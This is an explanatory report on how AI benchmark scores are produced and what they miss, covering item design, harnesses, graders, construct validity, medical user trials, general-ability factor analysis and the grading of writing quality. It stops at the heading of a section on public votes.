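# What standard AI benchmarks measure and what they miss: writing quality, calibrated uncertainty, instruction following and consistency

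## What is a benchmark score, and what do the standard tests ask?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. The models in this report are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, code or actions in reply to a request. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores beside those of its rivals, and much of the public comparison of models is based on these tables. The subjects tested include general knowledge, research mathematics, software repair and the licensing exams for lawyers and doctors.

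A benchmark score such as 96% depends on several choices, which are easiest to see by following a single question.

### From one question to a published score

The unit of a benchmark is the item: one question or one task. Take an invented item in the style of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023. Muons at rest live for 2.2 microseconds on average. A beam of them travels at 99.5% of the speed of light. What share survives a flight of 10 kilometres? The options are (A) fewer than one in a million, (B) about 2%, (C) about 22% and (D) about 80%. The answer key has C. A student who forgets that fast-moving particles decay more slowly will land on A. (Real GPQA items are harder than this.)

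The model receives the item inside a prompt, which typically includes an instruction to think the problem through and finish with a single letter. The prompt is part of the harness, which also includes the software, tools and limits under which a model takes a test. The harness determines whether the model can search the web or run code, and whether it reasons briefly or at length before answering. Companies let customers choose the amount of reasoning through an "effort" setting, with names like medium, high, xhigh and max.

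The model then answers, perhaps with a page of algebra and a last line that reads "C". The grader is whatever decides if an answer counts, and here it can be a few lines of code that find the final letter, compare it with the key and record a 1 or a 0. The code ignores the algebra, so a lucky guess scores 1 and a sound derivation with a slip in the last line scores 0. A missing answer usually scores 0 too. For example, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models on a family of puzzle tests, counts a task without an output as incorrect.

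The score is the average of those ones and zeros. GPQA Diamond, the subset that most companies report, has 198 items, so each is worth about half a percentage point. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 96.0%, or about 190 right answers. For each test in the announcement, OpenAI printed the highest score that a model reached at any effort setting.

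### What the items look like

Most knowledge tests use questions like the muon question. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in fourteen subjects, including law and economics. Each has up to ten options, so random guessing scores roughly 10%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Its questions were meant to be hard to answer with a web search. When skilled people from other fields tried them, with unrestricted internet access and half an hour or more per question, they got about a third right.

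Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, gives no answer choices for most of its 2,500 questions. One published sample asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Because models word the same answer in different ways, a second model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. Testers run the exam with or without tools such as web search, and the scores are not interchangeable. A June comparison by the trade magazine R&D World (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them.

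The best-known hard mathematics test is FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. Its problems can take specialists hours or days, and each has an answer, such as a number, that a program can check. One sample problem gives conditions that determine a degree-19 polynomial and requires its value at 19, a 25-digit integer. FrontierMath uses this format because such answers are practically impossible to guess by luck. But the program checks only the answer, so a model that reaches the right integer through a shrewd but unproved conjecture gets full marks.

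The ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize Foundation, try to measure reasoning with as little prior knowledge as possible. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of its answer has to be correct. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games. At each step the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to discover both by acting.

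ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on whether it completes the levels of a set of games and how many actions it takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first, and the median number of actions among those who completed a level became the human baseline for that level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline, and extra actions lower its score. ARC Prize runs the test under two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, through features its developer built. The choice of harness can change a score by tens of points, so an ARC-AGI-3 score means little unless the harness is reported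 with it.

Coding benchmarks grade answers by running software tests. SWE-bench draws its items from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. In one item, a user of the astronomy library Astropy reports that a function returns the wrong matrix when one compound model is nested inside another. The AI model gets the report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a patch (a set of edits). The harness applies the patch and runs hidden tests, some of which failed on the original code and some of which passed. All of them must pass with the patch, or the item scores zero. The project's own fix changed one line, but an untidy 200-line patch would get the same score if it passed every test.

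SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 items that programmers screened by hand, was long the standard coding benchmark in release tables. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on it in R&D World's June comparison, although OpenAI had said in February that the test had lost its value. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a newer test, FrontierCode 2.0 from the coding company Cognition, as measuring whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project.

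Some benchmarks reuse existing professional exams. The multiple-choice part of the American bar exam has 200 questions with four options each. A typical question might describe a buyer who phones to withdraw an offer an hour after the seller mailed an acceptance, and ask whether a contract exists. Medical licensing questions give a patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Answers are again graded against a key, except for the bar exam's essays. How well a passing score reflects skill at legal or medical work depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its score is said to measure.

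Licensing exams are no longer prominent in model announcements. In March 2023, OpenAI mentioned a simulated bar exam in the opening paragraph of its GPT-4 release. Its September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra has no licensing exams, and its medical entries include HealthBench Professional, where the model writes free-form answers.

### Grading answers that have no key

A reply to a worried patient, a business plan or a web page can be good in many ways, so a program can't grade it against an answer key. One option is to have people grade it. In AA-3D, for example, human graders rate how well models build interactive 3D scenes. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, reports 1318 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But human grading is slow and expensive, and two graders may disagree about the same answer.

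A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks one by one, which leaves less room for disagreement. In OpenAI's HealthBench tests, physicians wrote the criteria, such as whether a reply to someone describing an emergency tells them to call an ambulance. The grader is now often a language model, called a model judge. It reads the task and the answer, usually along with a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a mark. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used its older model GPT-5.4 as the judge and adjusted the scores for answer length.

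Judges can also compare two answers and pick the better one, and the results may not agree with rubric scores. AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, reports both kinds of score. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the head-to-head ranking, 1,800 to 1,785, although Franzen points out that Fable met the written requirements more often. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, noticed that Opus kept its lead on tests where a judge evaluates the finished work.

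A preference leaderboard hands the comparison to the public. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 and later renamed LMArena. A user types any request, sees two answers from anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns the models' names. A statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings, choosing for each model the number that best accounts for its wins and losses against all the others. On the customary scale, which comes from chess, the ratings *R* of models A and B translate into a chance of winning:

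$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of comparisons, and a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%. If AA-Briefcase uses the same scale, Opus's 15-point lead over Fable means that the judge would prefer Opus in about 52 comparisons out of 100. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,800 means nothing by itself.

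### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

The companies had by then moved on from several of these tests. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2, which do not include GPQA, FrontierMath or SWE-bench. The figures below for the older exam-style tests therefore date from September. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so only Fable appears.

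| Family | Test | Leading scores | Date (2026) | Harness or grader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% | September | Best effort setting | OpenAI |
| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%, GPT-6 Astra 57.2% | September | With tools, best effort setting | OpenAI |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% | September | Best effort setting | OpenAI |
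| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% | December | Standard harness | Faisal |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% | December | Provider adapter | Faisal |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | November | Fable at xhigh effort, Carbon at medium | Franzen |
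| Professional | HealthBench Professional | GPT-6 Astra 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9% | September | GPT-5.4 as judge, adjusted for length | OpenAI |

Several organisations combine separate tests into one index, and many readers see only the combined score. Claude Fable 5.2, at its max setting, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-November. Mowshowitz found that at xhigh it was level with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Epoch AI's index puts many benchmarks on a common scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the leaders on that index.

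An overall index can hide how models rank on a particular kind of task. One generation earlier, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job, at least as measured by these tests.

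Nearly all of these tests reward one checkable final answer, given once. GPQA takes a letter, FrontierMath a number, and SWE-bench a patch that passes or fails. Even a long ARC-AGI-3 game is scored by levels completed and actions taken. This makes marking quick and hard to dispute, but it leaves out clear writing, since a correct letter earns full marks however muddled the explanation before it. The tests also don't measure calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, because a confident error and "I don't know" both score zero. They barely test instruction following, because an exam question gives the model little to misread and no occasion to add unrequested work. A single answer also can't show consistency, which is whether the model would answer equally well if the question were reworded or asked again another day.

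## When does a high score show that a model will be useful?

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot on its website to tell patients what to do about their symptoms. The vendor reports that the underlying model scored 90% on questions from medical licensing exams, and the clinic's manager concludes that it will give patients good advice. The conclusion may be right, but it needs four premises:

1. The items are a fair sample of the ability, which here is medical knowledge.
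2. The grader gives marks for that ability and for nothing else.
3. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.
4. The ability is what the job needs.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality traits. Construct validity depends on the claim someone makes from a score as much as on the test. The manager's 90% could be good evidence that the model knows textbook medicine but poor evidence that it can advise a worried patient.

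### How the premises can fail

No test can include every question about mathematics or medicine, so the questions it does include have to represent the rest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not show that a model can handle harder arithmetic. An average score can also hide weaknesses in particular topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of a set of competition problems on which the overall score was 54%, but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%.

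On multiple-choice questions, a model can get credit for ruling out implausible options rather than working out the answer, but patients don't provide a list of possible answers with their symptoms. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which presents a test of multi-turn medical consultations, reports that most of the models' apparent accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices.

A grader can also withhold marks that a model deserves. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The test made the model pick a letter from A to D and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, put one of the emergencies, an asthma attack, to five other models, 25 times with the letters and 25 times without.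 GPT-5.2 picked the right letter 4 times, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The effect was much smaller over the full set of 17 scenarios, where average accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% on messages written as a patient might write them. So the exam format did understate what the models could do, but they still got about 30% of the patient-style messages wrong. (Two language models graded the free-text replies.)

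Exam questions also differ from real use because whoever writes them has already chosen the facts that matter and stated them clearly. In a clinic, much of the work is getting those facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read a referral letter and questioned the patient before any examination. The diagnosis they made at that point agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

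Finally, a test may measure one ability well when the job needs another. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which AI systems tested well but disappointed in use. Code generators can do well on tests that check only whether a program works, yet nearly 40% of the solutions in one study had security holes. Students may finish more exercises with an assistant but know no more once it is taken away. A widely used hospital sepsis alarm, a statistical model rather than a language model, looked strong in its developer's own checks. In use, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their cases to illustrate a problem, so the collection shows how a good score can mislead, but not how often it does. They propose measuring how much better people reach their goals with a system than without it.

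### How often benchmark authors check

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark authors support the first steps of this inference. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts answered 21 questions about what the authors wanted to measure, the items, the grading and the authors' claims.

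| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality to be measured | 78.2% |
| A definition that is also widely agreed | about 41% |
| Items taken at least partly from whatever data was at hand | 39.3% |
| Items drawn at least partly at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Grading at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
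| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

The clinic's manager should worry most about the 31.2%, because it means that more than two thirds of the papers made no comparison with a more realistic setting. Their readers have to guess whether the scores carry over to actual use. The low figure for agreed definitions is partly excusable, because "reasoning" and "harmlessness" have no settled definitions. But without them, two papers can both report progress in reasoning and mean different things by it.

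The percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two experts agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review leaves out anything published after 2024 and most tests that companies publish on their own, so it does not cover ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierCode 2.0.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

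1. Define the quality, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that quality and only that quality. A strict output format also tests formatting, for instance, so authors should test that skill separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. When reusing an older dataset or a human exam, report its weaknesses.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items secret.
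6. Compare models with statistical methods, and report the uncertainty.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the quality or for some unrelated reason.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, including its relevance to real applications.

GSM8K, a 2021 set of school-level arithmetic word problems, does fairly well on Bean and colleagues' checklist. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch, said what they wanted to measure and reported results over several runs. But they did not analyse the errors or hold back any items, and models later did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about citing it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

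### The bar exam

Professional exams seem to avoid many of these problems, since experts write them and society already relies on the results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the top 10% of test takers. Most American states use this exam.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) examines the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. A percentile depends on the comparison group, and the 10% figure fits people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Their scores were unusually low because many had failed the previous July and were trying again. Against a July group, Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. It was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and the 48th of those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at roughly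 the 42nd percentile of first-time takers and the 15th of those who passed. Martínez could reproduce the multiple-choice score but found problems in the grading of the essays.

Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that its exact percentile on the bar exam no longer matters to anyone choosing a model. But even a perfect score wouldn't be enough to show that a model will be useful to a law firm. By the time law graduates take the exam, most have spent three years reading long files, meeting deadlines and asking questions when something was unclear. The exam barely tests these skills because its designers could assume that candidates had them, but a law firm can't assume that a language model does. GPT-4 also did worst on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work.

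### A medical trial with real users

For medicine, researchers have tested the inference directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean led both this trial and the benchmark review. The trial is also known by an earlier title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.)

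Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer could name. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios in total.

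When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the model users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that just under half of the control group did.

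The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% with the full scenario. This was partly because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A larger loss came after the models replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

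To see whether exam scores could have predicted these failures, the researchers gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark made from licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. On several topics, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The researchers also tried replacing human participants with a language model playing the patient, which is cheaper. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi argued that AI systems need tests with real users for the same reason that new medicines need clinical trials.

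Participants in the trial were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The trial tested only three models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher exam score helps its users more. The lack of correlation it found was mainly across topics.

### What later models have changed

The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but it is still unclear whether they are better at getting facts from patients and communicating advice to them.

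In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran a small test with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four scripts in which a patient's first message is vague and sounds harmless, and the danger emerges later. One patient thinks they have food poisoning and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. This happened in none of the 12 when the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, so the models could interview a patient but usually didn't without being told to.

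*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google, suggests that the way a chatbot gathers information matters. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis, and their lists of five likely diagnoses were on average 27.6% more accurate. All five versions used the same underlying model with different instructions, so a benchmark score for the model could not have predicted this difference. The researchers had to rely on diagnoses that participants reported themselves, and only 1,228 people supplied one.

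Even when models can interview the patient, they may do worse than doctors on difficult cases. In *MedRoundsQA*, resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patient in 60 hard cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians used fewer turns. Newer models have also not always been better at judging how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer models. The best model got 78% of the cases right.

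There is less evidence on whether users can now make better use of the advice. People with some training can. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without. Results from a Boston clinic, where 98 patients talked to Google's chatbot before their appointments, are also encouraging. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). But the study had no comparison group, and Google's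 parent company paid for it.

None of these studies repeats the 2024 trial with a current model, untrained members of the public and a control group. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o did, particularly when instructed to ask questions. It is still unknown whether ordinary users do better with them than with a search engine.

### Does one general ability predict the rest?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. If a single general ability explains this, a high score is evidence of how well a model will do jobs that nobody has tested.

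Factor analysis is the usual way to examine this idea. Psychologists developed it to study human intelligence, and in its simplest form it treats each score as the sum of two parts:

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a model's score on test *i*, *f* is its general ability, and *e*ᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on general ability. If all quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* should be λᵢλⱼ. Researchers observe the correlations and estimate the loadings from them.

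The high correlations between test scores support the objection. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, summarises the earlier studies. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A single factor, with an average loading of 0.81, accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied 77 models on seven benchmarks and found that the main component captured about 80% of the variation. They could also predict scores on more complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks from the main components.

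Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. The thesis analyzes the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, and this factor rose with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. When Kearns included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

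The thesis doesn't quite establish the point about size. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else also makes the scores rise together. An analysis that rescaled the scores but did not control for size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the rescaling, rather than the control for size, broke up the dominant factor. Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen puzzles slightly better than a method like Ruan's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some common factor probably exists, and it helps predict scores on other benchmarks.

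In one respect, this makes the 90% less informative for the clinic's manager. Psychologists expect a good test of medical knowledge to correlate more with other medical tests than with tests of geography or algebra, a property they call discriminant validity. If all the correlations are about equally high, the medical score shows that the model is generally good at benchmarks but gives little information about its medical knowledge in particular.

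The correlations also come from samples that mix very weak models with strong ones, whereas the manager is choosing among a few of the best. When the candidates are more alike, a correlation shrinks. If *r* is the correlation in the full sample, and the spread of scores among the candidates is a fraction *u* of the spread in that sample, the standard correction is:

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

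A correlation of 0.8 drops to about 0.32 when the spread of scores is a quarter as wide. General ability can therefore distinguish a frontier model from a small 2023 model but still be a poor guide to which of two frontier models is better at a given job. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rank in one order on Epoch's overall index and in the opposite order on its software engineering benchmarks.

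The objection fails altogether for a property that none of the tests measured. Take a model's skill at drawing out what a patient has forgotten to mention. This skill may well depend on general ability, but researchers can estimate its loading on general ability only from its correlations with the test scores, which they can't calculate until someone measures the skill. Until then, a loading of 0.9 fits the data as well as a loading of 0 or −0.5. Similarly, a general factor calculated from pupils' exam marks can't show whether the pupils are punctual, however many exams are added, until someone records when they arrive.

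Common test suites also have systematic gaps. Bohacek and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of labelled concepts, and checked which of them ten common benchmarks activated in a small Llama model. English football was among the best-covered topics. The least-covered concepts included many about the assistant's own situation, such as its instructions and how it should behave when a user asks it to role-play. The automatically generated labels are rough, and the ten benchmarks mainly test facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Still, a general factor from such a suite would contain very little information about how a model treats its instructions.

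Anyone using general ability as a shortcut therefore has to measure the missing property at least once, on enough models to estimate its loading on general ability. Bean and colleagues measured how well people fared with each model in their medical trial, but they tested only three models, which is far too few for that estimate.

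## Can a benchmark tell good writing from bad?

Clear writing is one of the properties that the standard tests leave out. Suppose the owner of a new 500-gigabyte drive asks a chatbot why Windows shows only 465. One possible answer is:

> No space is missing. The maker counts a gigabyte as 1,000,000,000 bytes, but Windows counts it as 1,073,741,824, so Windows shows the same drive as 465 gigabytes.

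Another is:

> Storage capacity confuses many computer owners, and there are several factors to consider. Manufacturers use decimal units, in which a gigabyte is 1,000,000,000 bytes. Windows, on the other hand, uses binary units, in which a gigabyte is 1,073,741,824 bytes. It is important to understand that both conventions coexist across the industry. As a result, Windows will show a 500-gigabyte drive as roughly 465. In summary, the discrepancy reflects a difference in measurement conventions, and no space is missing.

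The padded answer is three times as long and adds little beyond the names of the two kinds of unit. If the reference answer is that the maker and Windows count gigabytes differently and no space is missing, an accuracy grader gives both answers full marks. It would also give full marks to "500 × 10⁹ ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 465, no loss", which is correct and short but useless to most people who would ask the question.

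*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with higher benchmark scores also give more helpful answers, using several thousand open models. In place of human judges, it used reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers. When two models with at least 70 billion parameters were compared, the one with the higher average benchmark score was more helpful 54% of the time according to one reward model and 48% according to another, where chance would give 50%. This is only weak evidence, because reward models have biases of their own, but it gives no reason to treat an accuracy score as a sign of good writing.

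### What a grader could look for

Writing quality is easier to grade in parts:

| Part | What the reader needs | Fault in the padded answer | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | To follow the text, given what they already know | Unit names the owner may not know | Word and sentence length |
| Concision | No words they could do without | "It is important to understand that" | Length, repetition |
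| Order | Each point when it becomes useful | The reassurance comes last | Whether required sections appear in sequence |
| Accurate emphasis | Most weight on what matters most | A whole sentence on industry conventions | Very little |
| Voice | A manner that suits the writer and the occasion | It could come from any help page | Similarity to a known author's habits |
| Originality | Something other writers would not have produced | "Several factors to consider" | Overlap with other texts |

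A program can assess the aspects of writing that reduce to counting. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts from fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text "slop", the popular word for generic, low-quality AI prose. They then looked for ways to measure each fault automatically. They found measures for repetition, wordiness and difficult vocabulary, but no adequate ones for relevance, coherence or natural phrasing.

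The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common measure of difficulty, shows how little counting can capture. It gives the American school grade that a text supposedly requires:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Reversing the order of an essay's sentences would not change its grade. Shaib and colleagues tried to predict from automatic measurements which texts human editors would call slop, and the best method used sentence structure. Given one text that the editors had called slop and one that they had not, it could identify the slop about 68% of the time.

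### Do expert readers agree?

Shaib and colleagues hired professional copy-editors to mark faulty passages in news articles and in short answers to search queries. When three of them read the same articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

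$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. For the overall label, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, which is about the level expected by chance. A measure better suited to uncommon labels gave 0.07 to 0.21. The more passages the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop. They probably saw many of the same faults but disagreed about how many make a text slop.

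Readers may find it easier to compare two passages than to label one. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, compete with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models had to write 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Marilynne Robinson or Haruki Murakami. Both received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content. Three of the writers then compared each human passage with a model's without knowing which was which, and none judged their own work. Five lay readers compared the same pair, and the majority vote in each group determined its preference.

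| Who judged writing quality | Human passage preferred, models only prompted (150 pairs) | Human passage preferred, model fine-tuned (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay readers | 44.0% | 31.1% |

The last column shows the results after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors. The experts, who had strongly preferred the human passages, now preferred the model's in 62.2% of pairs. With only 90 pairs, that figure could easily be ten points off. The last column also covers 20 fewer authors and two fewer models, but these differences probably don't explain a rise from 17% to 62% in the experts' preference for AI.

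A companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), found that fine-tuning removed the "robovoice" of ordinary ChatGPT prose. In an imitation of Junot Díaz, Gemini 1.5 Pro had produced purple prose and clichés, while the fine-tuned model used Díaz's Spanish slang with some humour. So the experts had been rejecting a default style that further training could change. A writing score therefore applies only to a model as it was trained and prompted for the test, and the same underlying model might do much better or worse with different training or prompts.

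The experts agreed with one another moderately well on quality (kappas of 0.41 to 0.67), while lay readers agreed much less (0.07 to 0.22). In explaining their judgments, experts discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and whether a passage over-explained, while lay readers tended to favor whatever was easier to follow. One lay reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences.

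The experts are probably better guides to literary fiction. But a lay reader has to understand an explanation of a disk drive, so "easier to follow" is a very good reason to prefer one answer over another. A direct test of clarity would check what readers took away. The Oxford medical trial did something like this when it compared the conditions a model had suggested with the ones users named afterwards.

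### Public votes and the correction for style

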